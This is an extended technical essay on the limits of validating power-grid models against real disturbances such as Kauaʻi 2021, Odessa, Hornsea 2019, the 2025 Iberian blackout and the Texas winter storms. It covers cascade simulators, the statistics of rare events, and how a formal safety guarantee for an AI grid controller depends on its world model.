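The saving comes from an approximation. Let $\mathbf I$ be the current in a line and $\mathbf V$ the voltage across it, each written as a complex number that holds its size and angle. For a line with resistance $R$ and inductance $L$,

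$$\mathbf V=R\,\mathbf I+j\omega_0L\,\mathbf I+L\frac{d\mathbf I}{dt}$$

Positive-sequence models drop the last term. If the current's magnitude and angle oscillate at $f_m$ Hz, the dropped term is $f_m/f_0$ times as large as the term before it. This ratio is less than 2 percent for the slow swings between groups of generators, at about 1 Hz, but 32 percent for a 19 Hz oscillation.

Inverters can cause such fast oscillations, which rotors rarely do. Kenyon points out in *Future role of hybrid simulations in assessing the dynamic stability* that an inverter's current controller responds fast enough to interact with the transients that the simplification removes.

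Delays inside an inverter also matter more at high frequencies. Suppose its controls take 10 milliseconds to measure a change in frequency. The response then lags a 1 Hz swing by less than 4 degrees of the cycle but a 19 Hz swing by 68 degrees, so power that should oppose the faster swing arrives late and can amplify it. Simplified models usually leave out the measurement loop that causes this delay. They also describe only the balanced part of the voltage, although many faults affect a single conductor and some protection reacts to each conductor separately.

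EMT models can include all of this. ESIG (2022), an industry group, acknowledged concerns about the computing and staffing that EMT studies require but thought that skipping the studies would put reliability at notable risk. Manufacturers often supply the inverter models as black boxes whose internal settings users can't see. A whole-island study is still feasible. *Validation of Maui PSCAD Model* describes an EMT model of the Hawaiian island of Maui that its developers checked against a recorded fault and generator trip.

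### Kauaʻi: a prediction that held

Kauaʻi's grid has a peak load of about 82 megawatts. At 5:30 a.m. on November 21, 2021, a plant tripped while it was supplying 60 percent of the island's load. Four battery plants made up the loss almost at once, and nearly everyone kept their power. But frequency, voltage and power across the island oscillated 18 to 20 times a second for about a minute.

The utility had never seen this before. *With Inverters, an Island Adapts to Changing Physics of Power Grids* (O'Neil, 2026) describes how it had chosen its settings largely from its operators' experience. Its only dynamic model was a positive-sequence one, and when Hoke and colleagues later ran the event in that model, the oscillation didn't appear, as they had expected. No one seems to have simulated the trip beforehand to predict its effects, but a simulation in that model would have missed the oscillation.

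The grid has fewer than 80 buses, so the team could build an EMT model of the whole island. They had the manufacturer's black-box models for two of the battery plants and used generic models, tuned by playback, for the other two. They also tuned some settings in the manufacturer's models because they couldn't find out which values the plants had been using. The island model reproduced the oscillation, including which plants swung against which, but not the exact curves. *Analysis of November 21, 2021, Kaua‘i Island Power System 18–20 Hz Oscillations* (2023) says the aim was to capture the mechanism, and reports a sensitivity study of about 40 control parameters.

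The two plants with the manufacturer's models were driving the oscillation. Both used grid-following inverters, which track the voltage wave with a circuit or program called a phase-locked loop and inject current in step with the wave. To respond within the 50 milliseconds the utility required, the plants had fast loops and aggressive settings. After the trip weakened the grid, those settings and a delay in measuring frequency made the oscillation self-sustaining.

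Hoke and colleagues tried three remedies in the EMT model. They then repeated the tests with a real inverter of the same make and model, connected to a real-time simulation of Maui's grid. They tested the first two remedies on seven versions of that grid, from strong to extremely weak.

| Change | EMT model of Kauaʻi | Real inverter on simulated Maui grid |
|---|---|---|
| Raise the droop constant from 3 to 4 percent | Oscillation dies away | Stable in 5 of 7 grids |
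| Cut the gain of the phase-locked loop from 0.15 to 0.10 | Oscillation dies away | Stable in 5 of 7 grids |
| Convert a plant to grid-forming control | Oscillation dies away fastest | No 18 Hz oscillation after a fault on the strongest grid |

The droop constant is the fall in frequency that would make a plant raise its output by its full rating. At 3 percent, a drop of 0.7 Hz calls for an increase of 39 percent of the rating, and at 4 percent only 29 percent. The utility had made this change soon after the event, before the EMT model existed, accepting weaker frequency support in return for better damping.

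A grid-forming inverter is designed to hold its own voltage wave steady instead of following the grid's, so it responds to a disturbance without first measuring frequency. The team simulated two generic kinds of grid-forming control at each of three plants, and every combination stopped the oscillation. This prediction was easier to trust than one from a single tuned model because it didn't depend on which generic model they chose.

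The plant's owner and the utility converted one of the two troublesome plants by August 2022. On April 2, 2023, the same generator tripped again, this time at 26.2 megawatts, and no significant 18–20 Hz oscillation followed. The second plant was still grid-following, but it stayed stable too.

Hoke and colleagues call this strong experimental evidence, and it is about as close to a repeated experiment as a working grid offers. The conditions weren't identical, because a 9.8-megawatt diesel generator was running in 2023 but not in 2021, which would have strengthened the grid. The milder droop setting would also have helped if it was still in place. The order of events is only partly clear. Labels on the published plots date the grid-forming hardware test to March 9, 2023, three weeks before the second trip, but the 2023 letter on the oscillation simulated only the first two remedies and left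 grid-forming control to future work.

The successful prediction covered one oscillation after one kind of trip. In January 2024, a protection error left a fault on the island's grid for several seconds, and all generation eventually tripped. The converted plant disconnected earlier than the utility's rules allow, possibly to protect itself from excessive current, while the island's older grid-forming plant met the requirement. The owner has since installed a fix. Hoke and colleagues note that limiting current may be harder for grid-forming inverters. The utility wants to see better performance during faults before it converts the second plant.

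### Odessa: the same fault a year later

On May 9, 2021, a fault near Odessa, Texas, led solar plants up to 200 miles away to cut their output by a total of 1,112 megawatts, although protection cleared the fault normally. TRC's *NERC Issues Odessa Texas Disturbance Report* attributes the largest share of the loss, 389 megawatts, to phase-locked loops losing track of the grid's voltage. NERC's *Odessa Disturbance* (2021) called for validating the system model.

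Another disturbance occurred at the same location just under 13 months later. NERC's *June 2022 Odessa Disturbance* describes it as nearly identical to the earlier one. A fault on one conductor lasted three cycles, or 50 milliseconds. NERC's *2022 Odessa Disturbance Webinar* reports losses of 1,711 megawatts of solar and 844 megawatts of conventional generation, and a minimum frequency of 59.7 Hz.

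ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, counted 14 solar sites that lost more than 10 megawatts (ERCOT, 2022). Nine of them had also lost output in 2021, including eight of the ten facilities identified in NERC's first report. For these nine, assuming the same behavior as in 2021 would have given a good forecast. The other five had been offline or still in commissioning in 2021, or had ridden through that fault, so the 2021 recording was little help in predicting their losses.

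Some of the inverters tripped because the voltage angle had jumped. A second ERCOT (2022) presentation explains that this type of trip protection comes mainly from local distribution networks, where it keeps an isolated section from staying live while people work on it. The transmission grid doesn't require it, and the inverters don't need it for their own safety. The manufacturer recommended raising the threshold from 15 to 35 degrees or switching the function off. As with a turbine's valve limit, engineers can't learn this threshold from recordings of smaller disturbances.

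Most of the model failures were of this sort. According to TRC's *Insights from the Odessa II Power System Disturbance*, NERC found standard library models that didn't match the real controls, incorrect parameters, missing protections and a lack of quality checks. NERC found these deficiencies in both EMT and positive-sequence models. An EMT model can represent a trip at 15 degrees only if the modeler has included it.

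Better equations would therefore not have been enough. NERC's *Odessa Disturbance Follow-Up* reported that the studies done before new plants began commercial operation were too weak to find such problems.

### Hornsea: a warning that stayed with the owner

On August 9, 2019, lightning struck a transmission line in England. Protection systems cleared the fault in under a tenth of a second, and small generators on local networks shut down, as the operator expected. But within seconds, the Hornsea offshore wind farm and a gas plant at Little Barford also cut their output. National Grid ESO (2020), then the grid operator, reported that these two cut 1,378 megawatts, more than the 1,000 megawatts of automatic backup. About a million customers lost power.

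Hornsea accounted for more than half of that loss, falling from 799 to 62 megawatts. Watt-Logic's *9 August blackout* (2019) quotes the wind farm's owner, Ørsted, who attributed the drop to an electrical resonance with too little damping. The wind farm first supported the voltage as intended, but a few hundred milliseconds later its control system responded unexpectedly, and protection disconnected most of the turbines.

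Accounts differ on whether there had been a warning. Energy UK's *Great Britain power system disruption on 9 August 2019* (2023) reports that Ørsted had fully modelled and physically tested the plant, with no sign that it would respond to such a fault as it did. According to Current News' *Blackout investigation*, Ørsted's modelling had shown problems with the voltage controls at the full output of 1,200 megawatts. Ørsted hadn't told the grid operator, but had scheduled a software update for August 13. The voltage instability had also appeared about ten minutes before the lightning strike, without shutting the plant down.

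The two accounts can both be true if the plant passed its compliance tests and the trouble appeared only in simulations at full output. In that case the model correctly identified a weak part of the control system, but the plant failed at two thirds of the output at which the model had shown problems. Anyone who assumed that problems would begin only at 1,200 megawatts would have been badly wrong. The grid operator didn't have even that figure.

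The manufacturer installed the new software on August 10, so a model tuned to the previous day's recording would have accurately represented a control system that was no longer in use.

### Spain: plants that did not do what the plan assumed

The *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) from ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, describes the April 28, 2025 blackout in Spain and Portugal as the first of its kind in Europe, caused by voltage that was too high. The blackout didn't depend mainly on very fast controls.

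Bialek (2026) explains how an underused grid can raise its own voltage. A transmission line produces reactive power in proportion to the square of its voltage and absorbs it in proportion to the square of its current:

$$Q_{\text{line}}=aV^2-bI^2$$

Here $a$ and $b$ are constants of the line. When the current is low, the line produces more reactive power than it absorbs, and voltage rises. Shortly after noon, power began to oscillate across Iberia and between Iberia and the rest of Europe. Operators damped the oscillations by cutting exports and connecting more lines. Each line then carried less current, which pushed voltage up.

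Conventional plants can absorb the surplus by adjusting the current in their rotors. Most of Spain's renewable plants ran at a fixed power factor, which ties their reactive power to their output:

$$Q=P\tan\varphi$$

At a power factor of 0.98, for example, a plant absorbs about 20 megavars for every 100 megawatts it produces, whatever the voltage. Soon after 12:32, large renewable plants reduced their output by about 500 megawatts. At that power factor, this would have removed about 100 megavars of absorption just as the grid needed more. Plants then began to disconnect because of high voltage, and each disconnection removed more absorption. Within about 20 seconds, the grid lost 355 megawatts of generation near Granada, 727 near Badajoz and 928 across several provinces.

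The size of the loss alone doesn't explain the collapse. Spain's operating rules require the grid to withstand the loss of 3,000 megawatts after a severe fault, and these three steps totaled about 2,000.

Each day Red Eléctrica, Spain's grid operator, calculates which conventional plants must run to control voltage. According to Power Technology, its operations chief told reporters that the calculations for April 28 showed there would be enough voltage control. But Red Eléctrica (2025) states that these calculations always assume every plant meets its obligations.

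Many plants did not follow the rules. Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*, an account of the panel's 472-page report, reports that several large conventional generators reached their reactive-power target less than 75 percent of the time. At some plants, overvoltage protection acted below the required threshold or without the required delay. Small rooftop systems, which grid operators could barely observe, also disconnected. The daily calculation may have been right for a grid on which everyone complied, but recordings of reactive power on ordinary days could have shown that not all of Spain's plants were complying.

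Sources disagree about whether voltage changes gave warning of the 2025 Iberian blackout. Red Eléctrica's *Blackout in the Spanish Peninsular Electrical System the 28th of April 2025* (2025) found no sign at noon that could have predicted the blackout, and attributed it to a combination of factors beyond the usual standard, which requires the grid to survive the loss of any single element. Rouco (2026), in *The blackout of the Iberian Peninsula on April 28, 2025*, points to April 22 and 24, when voltages moved by tens of kilovolts within minutes. On April 28, only 11 large thermal units were running, fewer than on any other day that year.

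Rouco and two colleagues also simulated the collapse afterwards, using a snapshot of the grid at 12:30 that they reconstructed from market and operating data. They wanted to find out how much renewable generation could disconnect before voltage at a substation near Seville went out of control.

| Simulated case | Margin before collapse (megawatts) |
|---|---|
| April 28 as it was | 1,268 |
| With the plants scheduled for April 30, including five gas units in Andalusia | 2,758 |
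| Without the line and reactor switching between 12:00 and 12:30 | 2,964 |

Rouco counts 1,635 megawatts in the first three disconnections, so the model correctly gives a collapse for the actual grid and survival for the other two. Rouco concludes that the lack of conventional plants with voltage control caused the blackout. Two utilities with conventional plants, Endesa and Iberdrola, commissioned the study, and Red Eléctrica blames such plants for failing to control voltage. The last row also leaves out the oscillations that led operators to switch those lines and reactors. A margin calculated from a snapshot can't show what the oscillations would have done without the switching.

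ENTSO-E's panel ran its own simulations. According to Power Magazine, more reactive-power reserves could have prevented the cascade. UKERC's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* quotes a finding that even significantly more inertia would not have kept Spain and Portugal synchronized with the rest of Europe. The models could therefore explain a great deal once engineers knew how the plants had behaved, but nobody can rerun the day to check what more reserves or inertia would have done.

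Predicting such an event would still be difficult, because protection turns tiny differences in voltage into large differences in outcome. *The Iberian Blackout* (2025) applied three of the changes that preceded the Spanish cascade to a synthetic grid of 2,000 buses, which is not a model of Iberia. In the grid's original state, the voltage at the most exposed plant was 1.0999996 times its normal value at the end of the 60-second simulation. The plant's protection starts a timer at 1.10 times the normal value and disconnects the plant a second later. No recording could calibrate a model precisely enough to predict whether a real plant this close to the threshold would cross it.

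### Large electronic loads

Customers' equipment is changing as well. A large data center can draw as much power as a small city, and it does so through electronics and backup supplies that have their own control software. In October 2024, Texas operators traced a 23 Hz oscillation to a single large electronic load. The oscillation appeared when the load drew about 320 megawatts and stopped when the load drew less. A firmware upgrade ended the problem. Engineers who later studied the event had no dynamic model of the load. In another case, the backup power systems of a data center began to oscillate when four nearby hydroelectric units reduced their output.

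The best-known event, which involved no oscillation, occurred on July 10, 2024, when a failure on a 230-kilovolt line in northern Virginia caused six faults in 82 seconds. Protection systems cleared each fault correctly, but about 1,500 megawatts of data-center load switched to backup power and stayed there. NERC's review found that some of the backup systems counted voltage dips. They returned the load to the grid after an isolated dip, but after three dips within a minute they kept it on backup until someone reconnected it by hand.

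The formula for electronic load in the Brookhaven experiment has no such counter. An engineer who tuned its reconnecting fraction, $f$, to a recording of one dip would find that nearly all the load returned, and would predict the same return after the sixth dip.

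## Rare and compound events in a finite record

Each of the six faults in Virginia was routine, but together they caused trouble because they occurred within 82 seconds of one another. Utilities have recordings of very few such combinations.

The number of possible combinations is enormous. In a grid with $N$ components, the numbers of pairs and triples that could fail together are

$$\frac{N(N-1)}{2}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{N(N-1)(N-2)}{6}$$

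A grid with 10,000 components has about 50 million possible pairs of failures and 167 billion triples. The western grid has 10 to 15 usable disturbances a year, so 25 years of records contain at most about 375. Even if each were a different pair of failures, they would cover less than one pair in 100,000. The same pair can also be harmless in April but dangerous in August.

### Why planners can skip most combinations

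Most of these combinations are harmless. When a line fails, its power moves mainly to nearby lines, so failures in Seattle and Phoenix usually have little effect on each other. Planners already require the grid to survive either one alone, and it will usually survive both together.

A pair of failures becomes dangerous when the second hits equipment that is carrying extra load because of the first. Suppose three parallel lines each carry 100 megawatts and can each carry 160. If one fails, the other two carry 150 each, which is within their limits, but if a second fails, the last line would have to carry 300. If each of the 10,000 components interacts this way with 20 others, planners have to consider 100,000 pairs, or 0.2 percent of all possible pairs.

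Planners find those pairs by running a quick calculation on many contingencies and saving detailed simulation for the worst ones. At one second per contingency, a single computer would need 19 months for all the pairs and about 5,300 years for all the triples. A thousand computers could finish the pairs in 14 hours but would need five years for the triples. These estimates cover only one set of operating conditions.

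*Benchmarking and Validation of Cascading Failure Analysis Tools* (2016), by Bialek, Ciapessoni, Cirio and other members of an IEEE working group, reviews several such studies. In one, a program screened about 31,000 multiple contingencies on a model of the eastern US grid with roughly 50,000 buses. The results agreed with earlier manual studies of some extreme events, and the program also found contingencies unknown to the utilities that might start a cascade. But 50,000 buses make more than a billion pairs, so the study covered only a tiny share of the possible combinations.

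Screening also relies on the model that engineers are trying to test. Before the first Odessa event, a study whose model lacked the solar plants' real protection settings would have ranked that fault as harmless, since protection cleared it normally. Planners would then have had no reason to simulate the fault in detail, so they would have had no prediction to compare with the actual event and reveal the model's error.

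### Failures that share a cause

Suppose two transmission lines each have a probability of 0.001 of failing on any given day. If the failures are independent, the probability that both fail on the same day is $0.001^2$, or one in a million.

Now suppose that half of each line's risk comes from storms. A storm arrives on 1 percent of days and makes each line fail with probability 0.05, which gives $0.01\times0.05=0.0005$. The probability that a storm brings down both lines is

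$$0.01\times0.05^2=0.000025$$

This is 25 times the figure for independent failures, and for three lines the ratio is 1,250. Each line fails at the same rate in both calculations, so an engineer with perfect statistics on single lines couldn't tell which calculation applies.

The general rule is short. Let $q$ be the probability that a line fails under a particular day's conditions. If two similar lines fail independently once the conditions are fixed, then

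$$P(\text{both fail})=E[q^2]=(E[q])^2+\operatorname{Var}(q)$$

where $E$ is the average over all days. The first term is the answer for independent failures. The variance is large when a few days are much more dangerous than the rest. The lines don't need any physical connection for this to happen.

*Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) describes the same effect in computer programs. When separate teams write two programs for the same task, both tend to fail on the hardest inputs. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) cites an experiment in which John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs. The versions failed together much more often than they would have if their failures had been independent.

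That experiment could detect dependence because the programs failed fairly often, about 7 times in 10,000 inputs. When failures are rarer, a record can miss it. In the storm example, both lines fail on the same day about once in 108 years, so a 25-year record has a 79 percent chance of containing no such day. In a more extreme example from Butler and Finelli, two programs each fail once in 100,000 hours and fail together once in 10 million hours, which is 1,000 times as often as independence implies. A 100-year test would probably show no joint failure.

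Utilities have thousands of pairs of lines exposed to the same weather, so they can detect dependence much sooner by pooling the records than by studying any one pair.

### The winter storms of 2021 and 2022

Power plants can also fail from a shared cause. In February 2021, extreme cold in Texas and neighbouring states left more than 4.5 million Texans without power, and at least 210 people died. According to FERC and NERC's *The February 2021 Cold Weather Outages in Texas* (2021), ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, had expected to have 82,513 megawatts available that winter and had calculated how much would be left over in several cases. The review added the case in the last row, which ERCOT had not included.

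| Case | Reserve (megawatts) |
|---|---|
| Normal peak demand, typical outages, very low wind | 10,919 |
| Extreme demand, typical outages | 5,892 |
| Extreme demand, extreme outages | 1,352 |
| Extreme demand, extreme outages, very low wind | −3,927 |

Leaving out the combined case was a mistake, but a fairly small part of the problem. The extreme outages and loss of wind power that ERCOT assumed add up to about 19,200 megawatts, but during the freeze an average of 34,000 megawatts was unavailable for more than two days. Demand would have reached about 76,800 megawatts without power cuts and other measures to reduce it, compared with 67,208 megawatts in ERCOT's extreme case.

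ERCOT had based its ranges on past experience. Its figure for typical outages averaged weekday mornings over the previous three winters, so it left out a severe freeze in February 2011. Including that freeze would have helped only partly, because unplanned outages across the whole affected region were more than four times as large in 2021 as in 2011.

ERCOT's ranges did allow for some dependence, as a simple calculation shows. Suppose a grid has 400 plants of 200 megawatts, and each is out of service with probability 0.1. On average 8,000 megawatts will be out. If the plants fail independently, the standard deviation is

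$$200\sqrt{400\times0.1\times0.9}=1{,}200\ \text{megawatts}$$

and only 5 percent of days will have more than about 10,000 megawatts out. ERCOT's extreme figure was also meant to be one that outages would exceed only 5 percent of the time, but it was nearly 14,000 megawatts. So past winters had already shown that plants sometimes fail together, though not on the scale of a historic freeze. In the simple calculation, 34,000 megawatts would be more than 21 standard deviations above the average, which means that independent failures could not plausibly have produced it.

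The cold raised demand, froze equipment at power plants and cut production of the natural gas that many plants burn. When operators disconnected customers to protect the grid, they also cut power to some of the facilities that supplied gas to power plants. Information about individual plants was also poor. FOX Weather's *Texas blackouts caused by frozen power generators, gas facilities* quotes the official review's finding that 81 percent of freeze-related outages happened at temperatures above the plant's stated design limit. A planner who trusted those limits would not have expected most of these outages.

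Planning from past data could still give a useful warning. MISO, which runs the grid in much of the central United States, projected a shortage of 5,591 megawatts if extreme demand coincided with the highest outages of the previous five years, although it thought it would probably have enough power to meet expected demand.

FERC and NERC's *Inquiry into Bulk-Power System Operations During December 2022 Winter Storm Elliott* (2023) found that simultaneous unplanned outages on the eastern grid peaked at 90,500 megawatts, about 13 percent of the generation planners had expected to have that winter. Most of the hardest-hit operators also significantly underestimated demand, even in forecasts made only days ahead.

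Outages from several causes grew together at PJM, one of the largest grid operators in the East. Between 6 a.m. and 6 p.m. on December 23, outages from fuel problems rose from about 600 to 9,000 megawatts, while outages from freezing rose from 2,600 to 10,800. According to the trade publication Utility Dive, gas plants made up 63 percent of the failed capacity across the eastern grid, and about 10,000 megawatts of gas capacity failed when pipeline operators cut the plants' firm gas supplies. Plants in different parts of the electricity grid may depend on the same pipeline.

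FERC and NERC count Winter Storm Elliott as the fifth time in 11 years that cold-weather outages endangered the grid. By then, planners had plenty of evidence that power plants fail together in the cold. But each of the last two events was larger than any previously recorded.

### Checking models of cascading failure

In a cascade, each failure puts more stress on the rest of the grid and makes further failures more likely. The next line to fail may depend on whether a current is just above a relay's limit, or on how far a hot wire sags towards a tree. Bialek and colleagues point out that similar initial failures on the same real grid can lead to different outcomes on different days. A simulator may therefore get the exact order of failures wrong and still be good.

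A simulator may be poor even if it reproduces the order of events in a past blackout. Researchers had to substantially change their component models before they could accurately reproduce the western blackout of August 1996, which cut off 30,390 megawatts of demand. In studies of this kind, researchers usually tune thresholds until the simulated sequence matches the real one, and the working group considers the result validated only for that blackout.

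The working group therefore also recommends comparing the statistics of many simulated cascades with those of real ones. The statistic most often compared is the distribution of blackout sizes, which has a heavy tail, meaning that very large blackouts are much more frequent than conventional methods predict. North America has had about 13 blackouts a year larger than roughly 300 megawatts. Suppose that blackouts above 3,000 megawatts are a tenth as frequent. If sizes followed a power law, blackouts above 30,000 megawatts would be a tenth as frequent again, or about one every eight years. If sizes followed an exponential curve through the same two points, such a blackout would happen less than once in a billion years. Since the 1996 blackout was that large, a simulator with an exponential tail must be missing something that makes large blackouts more frequent.

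Another useful statistic is the propagation, $\lambda$, the average number of new outages that each outage causes in the next step of the cascade. If $\lambda$ stays constant and below 1, one initial outage leads on average to a total of

$$1+\lambda+\lambda^2+\dots=\frac{1}{1-\lambda}$$

outages, which is 1.4 for $\lambda=0.3$ and 5 for $\lambda=0.8$. In records from the Pacific Northwest, the propagation rises as a cascade continues and then seems to level off. A simulator with constant propagation would underestimate long cascades if engineers set it from the early steps.

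Researchers have tested one simulator, OPA, extensively against western data. OPA is named after Oak Ridge National Laboratory, the Power Systems Engineering Research Center and the University of Alaska. It simulates centuries of a grid's operation, one day at a time. Each day, every line has a small chance of failing at random, which produces about one such failure every ten days across the grid. After a failure, the program recalculates the power flows, cutting off customers only where it has to. Every overloaded line then fails with a fixed probability, and the program repeats the calculation until no more lines fail. After a blackout, it raises the capacity of the lines involved, while demand grows by about 2 percent a year.

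In *Validating the OPA cascading blackout model on a 19402 bus transmission network* (2019), Carreras, Reynolds-Barredo and colleagues first tuned OPA on a 1,553-bus model of the western grid. Several sets of parameters matched the data reasonably well, another instance of the identifiability problem. They picked one set, scaled its two failure probabilities to the number of lines, and matched the data on a 2,504-bus model without further tuning.

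The same approach failed badly on the most detailed model, which had 19,402 buses. More than half of its lines were in tree-like branches, where each customer has only one route to the rest of the grid. In the smaller models, the shares were 11 and 19 percent. When the team collapsed each tree into a single bus, the match was good again. Restoring the trees but making their overloaded lines ten times less likely to fail also gave a good match.

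The result on the 2,504-bus model supports the scaling rule because the team didn't retune anything. The final match on the largest model is weaker evidence because the team chose the tenfold reduction in probability to fit the data. They had a physical reason for lowering the probability, but no physical basis for the size of the reduction. They also had detailed line outage records from only one utility over ten years, and had to assume that these represented the whole West.

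*Exploring cascading outages and weather via processing historic data* (2017) added weather to OPA and allowed initial failures to cluster in space. These changes improved the match for propagation and produced a good match for the amount of demand cut off. However, the paper set one weather parameter by fitting the number of outages in weather-related cascades, so agreement on that number doesn't test the model. *Obtaining statistics of cascading line outages spreading in an electric transmission network* (2015) compares how far outages spread in OPA and in real data. The comparison has to leave out repeated outages because the same line can fail more than once in a cascade on real grids but never does in OPA.

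A good statistical match helps a regulator estimate how often large blackouts will happen if utilities keep running and upgrading the grid as they do now. It is much less useful to an operator who needs to know whether a particular pair of failures is dangerous tonight, because two simulators can produce the same distribution of blackout sizes even if different lines fail in each. OPA's simplified power-flow equations also leave out voltage, so OPA could not reproduce a collapse like the Iberian blackout.

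Comparing simulators with each other can reveal where they are least reliable. On a model of the Italian grid, a fast cascade simulator agreed well with a detailed dynamic model in the early stages of a cascade, when slow overloads caused most failures, but not in the later stages, which largely determine how big a blackout becomes.

### What a clean record proves

Suppose a grid has gone 25 years without a certain kind of blackout. To see what this proves, let $p$ be the probability of such a blackout in one year, and assume that the years are independent. Butler and Finelli give the probability of at least one failure in $n$ trials as $1-(1-p)^n$, which applies to any small repeated risk, including an error allowed at each step of a safety proof. The probability of no failures is $(1-p)^n$. The usual upper bound on $p$, with 95 percent confidence, is the value at which a clean record would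 have only a 5 percent chance:

$$(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p\approx\frac{-\ln 0.05}{n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

After 25 years without an event, the upper bound on its annual probability is 0.12, or about one in eight. The true risk may be far lower, but the count alone isn't enough to establish that. Supporting a target of one in 10,000 a year would take about 30,000 years without an event.

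Littlewood and Strigini reach a similar conclusion by a different route. They start with an observer who has no prior opinion about the failure rate and has watched a system run for a time $t_0$ without failing. The probability that it runs for a further time $t$ is then

$$\frac{t_0}{t_0+t}$$

After 25 years without an event, the chance of another 25 is only one half. The observer would need about 10,000 event-free years to have a 99.99 percent chance of getting through the next year.

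Both calculations assume that future trials resemble past ones. If operators closed most of their conventional plants five years ago, perhaps only the last five years count, and the bound rises to 0.45 ($3/n$ is a poor approximation for so few trials). For a novel contingency there may be no comparable trials, in which case the record gives no bound.

The value of $n$ also depends on what counts as a trial. Twenty-five years contain more than 9,000 days, but if only severe freezes threaten the grid and three have occurred, $n$ is 3. Surviving all three shows only that the probability of failure in a severe freeze is below 0.63. Engineers also change the grid after every blackout, which complicates the count further. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on large software systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in about 5,000 years of running. Fixing the faults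 that show up leaves many of these rare ones in place.

A model's own record of predictions has the same limits. For an observer with no prior opinion, after $n$ successes in $n$ independent trials, Littlewood and Strigini put the expected probability of another success at

$$\frac{n+1}{n+2}$$

If a grid model has correctly predicted ten contingencies unlike those used to tune it, Laplace's rule of succession gives it an 11/12, or about 92 percent, chance of getting the next one right. That is good enough for planning but not for a controller that must almost never fail.

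Engineers can make the trials comparable when they check the results of screening, because they can choose which pairs to test at random. Suppose they pick 3,000 of the pairs that screening dismissed, simulate them in detail and find none dangerous. They can then be 95 percent confident that fewer than 0.1 percent of the dismissed pairs are dangerous in the detailed model. But if screening dismissed 50 million pairs, up to 50,000 could still be dangerous, and the detailed model could also be wrong.

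### Evidence besides the count

An engineer could fairly object that engineers judge a bridge by knowing how steel behaves, testing the parts and building in a margin, not by counting years without a collapse. A transformer that passes a test at 120 percent of its rated current will very probably cope with 100 percent, so one test covers a wide range of milder conditions. Some parts also exist in large numbers. If 10,000 identical circuit breakers run for three years without a failure, those 30,000 breaker-years support an upper bound of one in 10,000 on each breaker's annual probability of failure.

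Littlewood and Strigini accept this kind of evidence, and their mathematics has room for it. In one simple version, prior knowledge counts as $b$ additional years of clean running, so the chance of getting through the next year is

$$\frac{b+t_0}{b+t_0+1}$$

To reach 99.99 percent with a 25-year record, $b$ has to be about 9,974 years. Nearly all the confidence then comes from engineering knowledge rather than the record, which can be reasonable if the engineer has good grounds for it.

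The grounds for extrapolating from milder events to more severe ones are strong for wires and transformers, whose risk of failure rises fairly smoothly with stress. They are weaker for software, which can fail on a particular combination of inputs that isn't obviously extreme. For example, backup systems in Virginia counted voltage dips. An engineer could have predicted their behavior by reading the control code, but not by testing them with a single severe dip.

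Testing components separately also doesn't show whether their failures are dependent. Butler and Finelli consider a system with three programs that runs once a second and fails only if at least two of them fail together. Each program has a one-in-a-million chance of failing on each run. If the failures are independent, the system has about a one in 100 million chance of failing each hour. If they may be dependent, the hourly probability could be anything from zero to about 1 percent. Tests of single breakers or power plants are similarly limited, and the winter storms show how much dependence between failures can matter.

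Simulation can supplement a short record, but 30,000 simulated years without a blackout are evidence about the model's behaviour and only indirectly about the grid's. Revisiting their earlier paper in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) agreed that cheap computing had made very long simulated tests possible, but added that the doubt then shifts to whether the test set-up is trustworthy. For a grid, that set-up includes the model. They also stressed that they had never claimed a fixed limit on what anyone could show, because the limit depends on the system and the available evidence.

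Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, argue for treating confidence in dependability claims formally, and expect expert judgement to remain part of the evidence. Some practitioners they respect refuse to attach probabilities to design faults because they think the numbers make self-deception easy, while others want to state the uncertainty openly.

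A small calculation shows why confidence matters so much. Suppose an expert is 99 percent sure that a grid's yearly risk is no more than one in 10,000, but can say nothing about the risk if that belief is wrong. In the worst case the overall risk is

$$0.99\times0.0001+0.01\times1\approx0.0101$$

or about one in 100, almost all of it from the expert's 1 percent of doubt. This is a pessimistic figure, since a mistaken belief about a grid rarely means certain disaster. To justify a lower one, the expert would need evidence about how badly the grid could behave if the model were wrong.

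## What a safety proof inherits from its model of the grid

Doubts about a grid model matter more if an AI controller relies on the model without a person checking each decision. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes requiring developers of safety-critical AI to supply a quantitative guarantee that their system is safe. It argues that testing alone can't provide one, because testers can try only some of the situations a system will meet. The guarantee could be a formal proof that the system always meets a safety requirement, or a proven upper limit on the probability that it doesn't.

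Such a guarantee has three components. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier checks that the system meets the specification, relative to the world model. For a grid controller, the world model would be the kind of dynamic model engineers tune to past disturbances, and the specification might require frequency to stay above 59.5 Hz after the loss of any one plant.

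The world model doesn't have to predict a single future. For each state and action it may give a set of probability distributions over what happens next, so a modeller can leave a quantity open when nobody knows how likely its possible values are. Let $\mathcal M_\pi$ be the set of all distributions over the grid's future that the world model allows when controller $\pi$ is in charge. In a simple version, the guarantee is

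$$\sup_{P\in\mathcal M_\pi}P(\text{the grid violates the specification})\le\alpha$$

where $\alpha$ is the risk that society has agreed to accept. If the true distribution belongs to the set, the real risk is also at most $\alpha$. If it doesn't, the inequality gives no information about the real risk. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore want the world model to cover every effect that bears on the specification and, where feasible, to over-approximate, which means allowing more possibilities than the real system has.

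They rank world models by how much safety each kind would provide if someone built it successfully:

- Level 0 has no explicit world model, only assumptions hidden in the training data and the design of the AI system.
- Level 1 is a trained simulator whose workings nobody can inspect.
- Level 2 is a machine-learned generator of causal models. People can test it by checking that it gives enough weight to models that humans have proposed.
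- Level 3 is one or more probabilistic causal models that human experts have fully audited.
- Level 4 is a model with a formal proof that it is a sound abstraction of the laws of physics.
- Level 5 needs no world model, because the specification has to hold in every possible world.

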